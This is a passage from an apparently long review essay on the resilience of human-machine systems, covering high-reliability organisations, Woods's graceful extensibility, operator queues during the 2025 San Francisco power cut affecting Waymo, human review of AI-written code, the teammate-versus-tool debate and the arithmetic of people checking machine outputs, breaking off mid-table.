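In the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, among them American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited the safety record to leaders who treated safety as a goal alongside performance, constant learning from near misses, backup people and equipment, and a culture that combined central rules with local authority. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing. This suggested that an organisation could escape Perrow's dilemma by shifting authority to whoever had the relevant information.

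Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The researchers themselves described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 highly critical components, and at any time NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers that allowed the Shuttle to fly with unresolved problems.

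The definition of high reliability is also loose. Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classed it as highly reliable if the count reached tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure aircraft carrier landings are fairly dangerous.

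Their reply helps Perrow but also exposes a weakness in his theory. If researchers reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no safety record can count against it. A fair test would require researchers to rate complexity and coupling before looking at the accidents. In a later exchange, Perrow maintained that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to him.

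Evidence from both sides suggests that slack is valuable. The distance between two aircraft, for example, gives a controller time to notice and correct a mistake, and engineers can often choose how much time to provide.

### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods brought similar concerns to the study of people and machines in the early 1980s. They treat a person and a machine as one joint cognitive system that notices problems, diagnoses them and plans responses. At Three Mile Island, the instruments detected some things and the operators inferred others, but the joint system failed to track the state of a valve. An investigator who examined the operators and the indicator light separately would find that the operators misjudged the situation and the light worked as wired, but could miss how the two together produced the failure.

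The same approach changes what counts as good performance. An autopilot may hold an aircraft steady without showing the pilots how much it is correcting. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it was near the limit of what it could do. Its corrections masked how little capacity the pilots and the machine together had left. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

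How resilient a joint system seems can depend on where analysts draw its boundary. During the San Francisco power cut, the system of Waymo's cars and remote agents largely recovered by itself, because nearly all the stalled cars eventually drove on. The system performed much worse if it also includes the ambulance and fire crews who encountered those cars.

### Graceful extensibility

Woods later developed a theory of how such systems succeed or fail when events surprise them. He assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, and derives ten provisional principles from these assumptions. The principles apply to any unit that adapts, whether a person, machine, team or company.

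Every unit can handle only a limited range of events. As demands grow, it uses up its remaining ability to respond, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. A unit with none left is saturated. A brittle unit collapses suddenly at this point, while one with graceful extensibility can extend its range when a surprise pushes it to its limit. No unit has enough capacity to handle every surprise alone, so each relies on neighbouring units that can share some of theirs.

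On this account, people and machines are interdependent because each can extend or use up the other's capacity to respond. A system is fit if it keeps some capacity in reserve and can get more from its neighbours in time. It is vulnerable if it works close to its limit, particularly if nobody can tell how close. It adapts by finding new capacity before its existing capacity runs out, for example by borrowing staff, dropping less urgent work or changing the plan.

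A fire commander who waits to call for more crews until they are clearly needed will get them too late, because the fire keeps growing while they travel. Commanders therefore try to hold a crew in reserve, even though an idle crew looks wasteful before the fire spreads.

Neighbouring units can also reduce each other's capacity to respond by doing what is sensible for themselves, a pattern Woods calls working at cross-purposes. For example, a hospital ward that refuses new patients to protect its own staff may fill the emergency department, which then has to keep ambulances waiting.

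### What would count against the theory

Woods's two assumptions are hard to deny, and anyone can describe a collapse afterwards as saturation. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a blog post about the theory, explains that Woods set six requirements for any theory of sustained adaptability, the ability to keep adapting as conditions change. One is that the theory provide a positive means for a unit to adjust how it adapts. The requirements state what a theory should explain but don't identify evidence that would refute the theory.

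Researchers can test some of the theory's more specific claims if they measure a unit's range in advance. Woods holds that a unit performs differently near its limit than far from it, so a unit whose performance declined at the same steady rate before and after reaching its limit would be evidence against him. If isolated teams handled surprises as well as connected teams with the same total staff, the claim about neighbours would be wrong. The worst result for practical use would be that spare capacity, measured beforehand, predicted collapses no better than past performance did, because managers would then gain nothing by monitoring it.

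### A queue that gives no warning

Suppose ten remote operators support a fleet of robots, and each clears one request a minute. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute, half of what the operators can handle. Then a storm affects the whole fleet at once, and requests rise to 15 a minute. The operators still clear ten, so the backlog grows by five a minute. After 30 minutes, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 15 minutes.

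The operators could not have seen the danger in their records from normal days. The table shows how long requests wait at different arrival rates, assuming random arrivals and handling times that vary around an average of one minute.

| Requests per minute | Share that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | less than a second |
| 8 | 41% | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 83% | 1 minute 39 seconds |
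| 15 | soon all of them | grows by 30 seconds every minute |

When demand rises by 60%, from five to eight requests a minute, the average wait is still only 12 seconds. Above ten requests a minute, the queue keeps growing. A manager who sees only the waits at five a minute cannot tell whether the limit is ten or sixty.

By chance alone, 15 or more requests would arrive in the same minute about once every three days, and the operators would clear the excess almost immediately. These short peaks could falsely reassure the manager that the operators can cope with 15 requests a minute. If the robots' problems were unrelated, half an hour at that rate would practically never happen, but the storm makes it possible by giving all the robots the same problem at the same time.

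The delays also continue after the storm. When requests fall back to five a minute, the operators reduce the backlog by five a minute, so they need another 30 minutes to clear it. Five extra operators would prevent the queue if they started when the storm began. If they arrived 20 minutes later, 100 requests would already be waiting, and each new request would wait nearly seven minutes for the rest of the storm.

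The harm the queue does depends on how tightly the system is coupled. A robot vacuum can wait harmlessly in a corner for 15 minutes, but a car stopped in a junction blocks other traffic and may cause further requests. Engineers can therefore reduce the harm by giving the robots somewhere safe to wait, even if they cannot add staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused a surge of this kind for Waymo's remote staff. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo cars stopped mid-ride across the city. A Waymo spokesperson told Fortune that most active trips finished before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots.

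Waymo attributes the delayed replies to a spike in requests. The city's figures fit that explanation, because nearly all the stalled cars eventually drove on, as they would after a late reply. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and a car that lost its connection and later regained it would leave a similar record. Waymo's statement does not include the number of requests or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot separate the two causes. The causes need different remedies, because extra staff cannot help a car that has no connection.

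The failed signals also tightened the coupling between the cars and the rest of the city. On an ordinary day, a car that hesitates for a minute delays a few drivers, but during the power cut, junctions were already congested and police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage. The company's shortage of capacity then reduced the city's capacity to respond, because emergency dispatchers spent much of their time on hold to its hotline.

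As city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo reduced the load by pausing its service, and it brought the cars back to depots in waves. It had already trained over 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, and it promised more training for emergency crews. In Woods's terms, this training extends the system by giving its neighbours, here the emergency crews, the means to help.

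The software update that gives cars information about outages should reduce the number of requests in another power cut, but it may not help with the problems a different disaster could cause. Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut communications as well as knock out traffic signals. Preparing for a repeat of the last disturbance makes a system more robust, but its graceful extensibility depends on how it handles disturbances its designers did not expect.

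### Human review of AI-written code

Programmers face a slower version of the same problem when AI tools produce code faster than colleagues can check it. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which others review before it is merged into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

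The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
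| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People absorbed much of the extra load by looking less closely, or at least by saying less, and automated reviewers took on much of the rest. If the volume and review figures share a starting point, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. There was also some queueing, as AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

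Several measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the software within a week or two than to open a new feature. AI-written changes also needed no more rounds of review than others. The proportion of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

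These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not settle whether quality suffered at all, because the measures miss service outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The share of reversals can also fall simply because there are more pull requests. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. For these reasons, He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

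The company had several advantages over Waymo. The load grew over months, a delayed code change does not block an ambulance, and managers had time to bring in another kind of reviewer. Woods could reasonably say that the company successfully extended its capacity. But the figures would be the same if the reviewers had only used up a safety margin that the company has not needed yet. The company also now depends on its automated reviewers. If they stopped working, the human reviewers would face a sudden surge much like the one in San Francisco.

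### Measuring resilience before a failure

Critics can fairly object that resilience is hard to measure before a disaster, even though it is easy to recognise afterwards. If researchers label systems resilient or brittle according to whether they survived, the labels cannot explain those outcomes. A good record is also weak evidence when failures are rare. A service with a 1% chance of an overload each day would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 days without one, so a clean record of that length could not confidently rule out an overload every few months.

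The National Academies recommend testing human-AI teams in abnormal situations, including ones beyond what the AI can handle. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe a way to do this that they developed with their colleagues at Ohio State University. They measure how well people and the machine perform together as the task becomes harder, rather than testing the machine alone. They plot performance against difficulty and use the shape of the curve to predict what would happen in situations they did not test.

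Suppose two systems each average 76% correct over five levels of increasing difficulty. One declines steadily from 84% to 68%. The other scores 98%, 97% and 96% on the first three levels, then drops to 60% and 29%. The averages don't show this drop, and a tester who stopped at the third level would choose the second system without knowing that it fails on harder tasks.

One published test of this kind involved about 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The researchers describe the test in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with highlighted notes on the patient's data, or with both. The researchers compared how well the participants' ratings separated emergencies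 from other cases.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergencies four points higher than other cases. The most accurate predictions would widen that gap to more than six points, while the most misleading would nearly eliminate it or reverse it, so that nurses would worry more about the patients who were not in danger. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, and notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

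The method revealed a limit that separate tests would have missed, because the nurses easily handled some of the AI's hardest cases without it. However, most participants were students reviewing old records, not staff on a busy ward. The study varied the quality of the AI's advice but did not overload participants with patients, so it measured a different kind of limit from the one in the queue example. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from the researchers' own university, calls it one of the largest experiments of its type, but its size does not show that the curves predict failures in real hospitals. Researchers would need to test this by making predictions for several hospitals and then tracking what happens there.

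AI Frontiers acknowledges that these tests are slow, expensive and unable to cover every situation. The testers also decide what counts as a harder task, so their scale may leave out disturbances they never imagined. A robotaxi company could simulate more and more cars needing help until waits grew longer, then repeat the test with a failing phone network. Such a simulation would have found the limit of Waymo's remote staff before December 2025, but only if it had included traffic signals failing across a large part of the city at once.

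## Objections to treating machines as team members

People and machines can rely on each other without being a team, and researchers have long disagreed about whether to call them one. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to two computing pioneers. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which the computer would work like a colleague. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed computers that would extend human intellect while staying under human control. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, revisits the question for recent AI.

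Critics can object that machines lack the commitments that teamwork requires, that calling them "teammates" encourages misplaced trust and blurs responsibility, or that the word adds no meaning beyond "interdependent system". The second objection concerns safety. The other two mostly concern vocabulary, although people may be in danger if they rely on a commitment that a machine does not have.

### Shneiderman's case for tools

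The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is a leading advocate of treating AI as a tool. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, he wants designers to think carefully about how people and their tools divide responsibility and control. In most cases, he wants them to combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. A digital camera, for example, can set the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings.

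Shneiderman also argues that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities and neglect what computers do better. For example, a Waymo car at a construction site can send images of the cones to a remote agent, who probably learns more from them than from a human colleague's description over the phone.

Critics reply that the tool metaphor works best for easy cases. According to the review, they complain that its supporters rarely choose examples of complex, mentally demanding work in which several activities run in parallel. A camera does nothing until the photographer operates it, whereas a robotaxi that sends a question to a human agent may resolve it while the agent is still thinking. Shneiderman could answer that the car still needs clear limits on what it may do alone, whether it is called a tool or a teammate.

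### Commitments that machines cannot make

In joint activity theory, which underlies the design account, the parties accept an obligation to coordinate, but a machine cannot accept an obligation in the way a person can. Suppose two paramedics are carrying a patient downstairs and one notices a broken step. She warns her partner even if nobody gave her a rule about broken steps, because she has committed herself to getting the patient down safely. A machine warns its partner only if its design or training leads it to. This difference matters most in situations the designers did not foresee, which the resilience account regards as especially dangerous.

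*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares people who use AI systems to the handlers of working animals, and doubts that an AI could be sincere. Engineers can program it to display signs of sincerity, but people who see these as mere programming may trust it less. A participant in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society forum discussion, reports another common argument, that machines lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness.

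Defenders of the term "team" often point to search-and-rescue teams that include dogs. A dog cannot promise anything or discuss the plan, but its handler still relies on it and coordinates with it. This shows that people can use the word for a partnership without human-like commitments. However, a handler has usually trained with the dog and does not overestimate what it understands. A chatbot's fluent sentences can more easily suggest an understanding it does not have.

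*AI, Trust, and Teaming* argues that AI systems are not agents, at least for now, but that handlers should view them as teammates because people and machines have to pursue goals together. Handlers must also remember that the systems are not agents and be willing to sacrifice them when necessary. A soldier who hesitates to send a robot into danger may put people at risk instead. The paper acknowledges that balancing the willingness to sacrifice these systems against bonding with them will be a continuing challenge for training.

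*Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) offers a more cautious defence, conceding that current AI is far from meeting the criteria for an effective teammate but arguing that engineers should work towards them. On this view, "teammate" describes a design goal, so using the word doesn't require claiming that the machine has already reached it.

Agreeing on definitions can settle much of this disagreement, but a machine would still lack a teammate's commitment to speak up when a plan goes wrong. Engineers can partly make up for this by programming the machine to raise certain problems. Fong, for example, had his robot ask about obstacles it was uncertain about, though this works only when the robot detects its uncertainty.

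### Misplaced trust and blurred responsibility

A machine's name can create expectations about what it does. An article in Communications of the ACM explains that "AI co-pilot" suggests a partner that works under human direction, converses fluently, has some motivation to pursue shared goals and can solve a broad range of problems. A user who expects all this from an AI office assistant may check its work too little. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told the magazine that calling AI a "partner" anthropomorphises it, and that people should treat it as a powerful tool.

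Human-like behaviour can have the same effect as the name. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, another review, finds that people look for signs that make an AI feel like a genuine colleague, such as a visible presence and human-like communication. A company can add these without making the AI more accurate. Some may still be useful, since the same review cites a study in which signals of an agent's ability and benevolence predicted how well people performed.

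Calling a machine a teammate can also change how people supervise it. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical plant where operators treat an AI system that helps plan repairs as a team member. They would oversee it through critical discussion and negotiate whether it could set the repair date or assign the crew. This discussion could reveal mistakes by the operators or the system, but it could also weaken the operators' control if the operators felt they had to win an argument before overruling the system.

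A machine cannot bear the consequences of a mistake, as a human team member usually can. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes a manager whose organisation has an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, staff ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question directs attention away from the people who gave Kevin the job and approved the results.

Defenders reply that a team can have a leader. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* holds that people should remain in charge and that an AI teammate should not take control from them. Lawless would allow exceptions, such as an airliner that stops a copilot from crashing it. In *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance* (2023), a collection Lawless co-edited, Tony Gillespie describes human-machine teams as hierarchies of responsibilities and actions. These replies show that designers can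 make responsibility clear while using the word "team", but experiments would have to test whether people act accordingly.

### An experiment with ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how a label affects how well people find errors. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisations listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. In a second session, managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents, depending on their field. The analysis covers the 813 who completed this session and passed an attention check.

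Wiles and colleagues randomly divided the managers into three groups. They told one group that an AI tool had written the drafts, another that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and the third that a human employee named Alex had. Within each field, the drafts were the same for all three groups.

Across the whole sample, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. The table gives approximate results for those managers, calculated by adding each label's estimated effects to the average for the AI tool.

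| Outcome | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Requested another review | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | about 0% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their flags that marked real errors. It was 16% lower for the AI employee than for the AI tool. Wiles and colleagues did not find this difference for the human employee, so the label "employee" alone does not explain the result.

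The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work also requested more reviews, so they were not just trusting it blindly. They were rewarded for requesting a review when they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalized for requesting one unnecessarily. Some of the extra requests may therefore have been sensible. But each request gives work to another person, who may already be overloaded, as the code reviewers in the resilience account were.

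The result is less certain than the percentages make it seem. If 23% of the final sample came from organisations that listed AI agents, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. The draft is also preliminary, and its findings need to be replicated.

The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had recently started using the AI tool and had used it to draft the documents, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months and had written the drafts as their direct report. A manager might reasonably check a familiar assistant less carefully than a new tool. However, the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and accuracy did not fall for him, so familiarity alone is an unlikely explanation.

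The draft found the effect only in a subgroup, but public accounts of the experiment make it look more general. Boston Consulting Group, whose research institute employs three of the draft's four authors, summarises the published article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. The summary reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had done the work, but does not mention the subgroup. Fortune (2026) also reports the decline for everyone who reviewed the AI employee's work.

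### Other evidence on names and labels

A human name does not always increase trust. Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, ran an online trust game with 1,077 Americans. In such a game, a player decides how much money to give an opponent, who may return some of it. Describing the hypothetical opponents as robots or AI did not affect how much participants trusted them, and participants trusted an opponent named "jdrx894" more than one named "Michael". The study predates the widespread use of chatbots, and risking money in a game differs from checking a machine's work.

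Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta found that presenting a language model as a teammate rather than a tool could improve how people perceived and interacted with it. But the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson warns in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026) that employees may resist the teammate label or feel that their organisation is devaluing them. Her recent work suggests that the label may make people less willing to work with AI agents. That reluctance could also harm safety if it led people to ignore a machine's correct warnings.

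Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) found that people thought they were more accurate when their technology had the role of "tool" rather than "teammate". If their actual accuracy was the same, the tool label raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Calling a machine a tool therefore may not protect people from overconfidence.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect people's acceptance of AI, and remarks that adoption of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence. Wiles and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a safety problem, but only for managers in organisations that formally treat AI agents as staff. They recommend that these organisations make a particular person responsible for each agent and set standards for reviewing its work. Those precautions would be useful even if the label turned out to have no effect.

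### Whether "team" adds anything

The case against the word "team" is strongest where researchers can explain a system's behaviour without it. For example, investigators of the Austin school bus incident can describe how the agent's wrong answer influenced the car without calling the two a team. The control account describes controllers and their actions, and researchers who study joint cognitive systems treat the person and machine as a single unit. An engineer could replace "team" with "interdependent system" in many design documents without changing any requirement.

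*Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* replies that the word helps researchers explore why people working together can outperform individuals. Studies of human teams can suggest questions that an engineer might otherwise miss, such as how a new member learns the others' habits. The term "interdependent system" is also broad enough to describe a pump and a valve. But although studies of human teams are a useful source of ideas, they don't show that machines work like human colleagues, so engineers still have to test each idea.

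Metaphors other than "teammate" can also produce design ideas. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes treating an AI as a "sidekick" that does some work itself and helps a person do the rest. The paper applies this metaphor to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and claims that it produced design ideas that earlier approaches could not have reached. To support that claim, researchers would need to give similar designers different metaphors and compare their designs. Until someone does, the choice among "teammate", "sidekick" and "interdependent system" is mainly one of vocabulary.

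### Dependence and trust networks

Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi describe interdependence without settling whether machines are teammates. In their contribution to *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance*, they model a network of people and machines that depend on each other for particular tasks and judge each other's trustworthiness. They distinguish actual dependence from what each party believes about it.

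Suppose a rescue crew enters a damaged building while an operator outside flies a drone to film an unstable wall and watches the video. The drone cannot detect movement, so the crew will get a warning only if the operator notices that the wall has shifted. The following table maps these dependencies.

| What is needed | Actual dependence | What the crew believes | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|
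| Pictures of the wall | The operator depends on the drone | The drone is filming | The drone is filming |
| A warning if the wall moves | The crew depends on the operator | The drone will warn them | The crew has posted its own lookout |
| A fresh battery | The drone depends on the operator | The operator will change it | She will change it |

The crew and the operator are right about the pictures and the battery but wrong about the warning. Neither knows that the crew depends on the operator for that warning, so nobody asks her to keep watching, and she looks away to answer a call. If the wall moves then, the drone will film it, but nobody will warn the crew.

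The drone can be trusted as a camera, but the crew mistakenly trusts it with a different task, so trusting it more would make their position worse. The helmsman of the USS John S. McCain was similarly mistaken about which station controlled the steering.

False beliefs can also create unnecessary dependence. If the crew could safely reach a victim by another route but believed it needed the drone, it might wait while somebody changed the battery. Correcting the belief would save time without any improvement to the drone.

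A complete map of dependencies and beliefs quickly becomes difficult to draw as a team grows. Three parties have six possible one-way dependencies for each task, and if each party has a belief about every dependency, there are 18 beliefs to check. Ten parties have 90 dependencies and 900 beliefs per task. Analysts would therefore need to focus on tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as the warning about the wall.

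Asking the crew and operator what they expect would be a practical start, though people may not think to mention an assumption they have never questioned. A rehearsal in which the wall appears to move could reveal such an assumption. Falcone and Castelfranchi planned to simulate their model later, so the model is more a way to describe these risks than a tested way to predict them.

### Akiyoshi on trust and institutions

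A passenger in a robotaxi also depends on people outside the network of car and remote agent, who train the agent, set rules for the service and investigate crashes. Passengers cannot check most of this work themselves, so they rely on institutions to do it. In *Trust in things*, a review in the same collection, Mito Akiyoshi draws on social science to consider how people could come to trust human-machine systems in real settings.

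*Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance* describes an approach that combines an ecological theory of actors and tasks, a theory of how social problems enter civic life, and political economy from the sociology of markets. An analyst applying the ecological theory to the San Francisco power cut would look at who had the task of moving a stalled car. A map of only the car and its remote agent would leave out the firefighters and emergency dispatchers who also had to spend time on the car.

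A theorist of social problems would also ask how the stalled cars became a matter for city hearings and regulators, when a company might otherwise have treated them as a private customer service problem. Political economists study the rules and interests that shape the market, so the robotaxi companies' refusal to tell Senator Markey how often remote staff step in would be relevant to them.

This wider view also affects what counts as a remedy. A better screen may help a remote agent judge one car's situation, but it does not give the fire service a faster hotline or a regulator the right to see the company's records. Akiyoshi's approach makes these gaps easier to notice, but it does not measure how much each contributes to accidents. A city could start by recording how long its emergency crews spend on stalled cars and requiring companies to report how many people were available to help.

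## Whether people and machines do better together than apart

The entropy and design accounts both predict that people and machines will achieve more together than apart if they fit together well. Lawless thinks a well-fitted team has more energy left for its work, and Johnson and colleagues think each party can make up for the other's weaknesses if engineers support the links between them. Sceptics reply that every link takes time and attention and gives one party a chance to spoil the other's work, so the harm from joining them can outweigh the benefit.

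Some researchers define human-machine teaming in a way that assumes people and machines do better together. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies of people working with autonomous agents, describes such teaming as a way to surpass what either can do alone, because agents calculate quickly and find patterns in large amounts of data, while people understand context and make ethical judgments. That is a reasonable aim, but these different strengths help only if the team follows the right party's judgment in each case.

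### The National Academies' statement on team performance

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* says that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". Lawless often cites this sentence in support of his theory, but he and his colleagues also point out that it came without a citation, and conclude that the Academies liked the claim but had no evidence for it. They still count it among the first direct evidence from outsiders for their theory, even though an unsupported claim is not evidence.

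The report's next sentence cites two works, a 1995 paper on military teams and a 2019 study, but as support for the importance of interdependence among team members. The committee also says that nobody has yet turned descriptions of human-AI teams into computational models or measured the relative importance of their features.

The statement could mean that nobody can predict a team's result by adding up its members' separate scores. This is easy to accept, since two people who can carry a sofa only together each score zero alone, and the sum of their scores does not predict their success. Lawless and Moskowitz take the statement to mean that researchers may never be able to unravel the effects of interdependence. The sofa example does not support that stronger reading, because the effect of interdependence is easy to see when one carrier lets go.

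Neither reading implies that a team does better than its members. A team's performance can also differ from the sum of its members' scores because it is worse, as when a crew quarrels. The committee writes that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. These conditions resemble the observability, predictability and directability of the design account, but they are the committee's judgment, not an experimental result.

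### Experiments that could test the statement

Researchers could test whether performance decomposes by swapping members between teams. Suppose two operators each work with two machines, and an experimenter records how often each pair succeeds:

| | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 70% | 80% |
| Operator B | 75% | ? |

Operator A's success rate is ten percentage points higher with machine Y than with machine X, and operator B's is five points higher than A's with X. If these gains simply add to the 70% success rate of A with X, B and Y should succeed 85% of the time. If they succeed only 65% of the time, the 20-point shortfall comes from the pairing, perhaps because B cannot read Y's display. The result would support the National Academies' statement and also show that researchers can measure the part of performance that comes from the pairing, which Lawless and Moskowitz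 doubt.

An experimenter should also follow the pairs over time, because Lawless expects performance to drop when a capable newcomer joins and to recover as relationships form. A team that kept its members would provide a comparison, since both teams might improve through practice alone.

Another test is to remove one party. Lawless and colleagues reason that if two factors are independent, removing one should not affect the other. An operator who works just as accurately after the machine is switched off was not relying on it for accuracy. If her accuracy falls, she was relying on it, but she may also have lost skill while the machine did the work, so the experimenter needs to know how well she performed before she used it.

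To find out whether a person and a machine do better together, an experimenter has to compare the pair with each of them alone. Lawless and colleagues similarly propose measuring a team's power against a baseline of individuals who do the same work outside a team. Many studies compare the pair only with the person. If the person scores 70%, the machine 90% and the pair 80%, such a study would show a ten-point gain, although using the machine alone would have been better.

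For some jobs, comparing a team with its members working alone is trivial because neither the people nor the machines can do the work alone. The National Academies describe a response that combined people, search dogs and drones after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. A drone could fly over the wreckage, but people had to process its data by hand after each flight. A researcher would learn little about such a group by comparing the drone alone with a rescuer alone. It would be more useful to replace the drone with another source of pictures and see how the rescue changes.

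### The arithmetic of checking a machine

The case against combining people and machines is clearest when a person checks a machine's answers. Suppose the machine is right with probability *a*. The person keeps a right answer with probability *k* and corrects a wrong one with probability *c*. The pair is then right with probability:

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose the machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the person corrects 50 of its 100 mistakes. The pair beats the machine alone only if the person changes fewer than 50 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, so *k*, the share of right answers the person keeps, must exceed 850/900, or about 0.944. The pair gets 923 cases right if the person keeps 97% of the right answers, but only 860 if the person keeps 90%.

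The standard rises as the machine improves. In this table, the person always corrects half the machine's mistakes.

| Machine's accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers the person can spoil before the pair does worse than the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 33% |
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

A checker who improved the accuracy of last year's results can therefore reduce it with this year's machine, despite being just as careful. An organisation can test for this by counting the mistakes its checkers correct and those they introduce. The pair is more accurate than the machine alone only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

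A person who becomes more suspicious of the machine will catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its right answers, so it is hard to improve on both by trying harder. Better design can help more. Suppose the machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and flags the 200 it is least sure of, which include 80 of its 100 mistakes. A person who checks only the flagged cases, correcting half the mistakes and spoiling a tenth of the right answers, corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 12, so the pair gets 928 cases right. If she checked all 1,000 cases at the same rates, she would correct 50 mistakes and introduce 90, and the pair would get 860 right.

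This example supports the design account's claim that the link between the parties can matter as much as their separate abilities. But it depends on the machine flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the flagged cases contained only 20 of the mistakes, the person would correct 10 and introduce 18 new ones, and the machine would do better alone.

The formula also assumes that the machine's accuracy stays the same when a person joins in. That is reasonable if the machine finishes its work before the person sees it, but not if the person supplies the information the machine uses.

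### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They yielded 370 effect sizes, which express the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

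| Comparison | Average effect |
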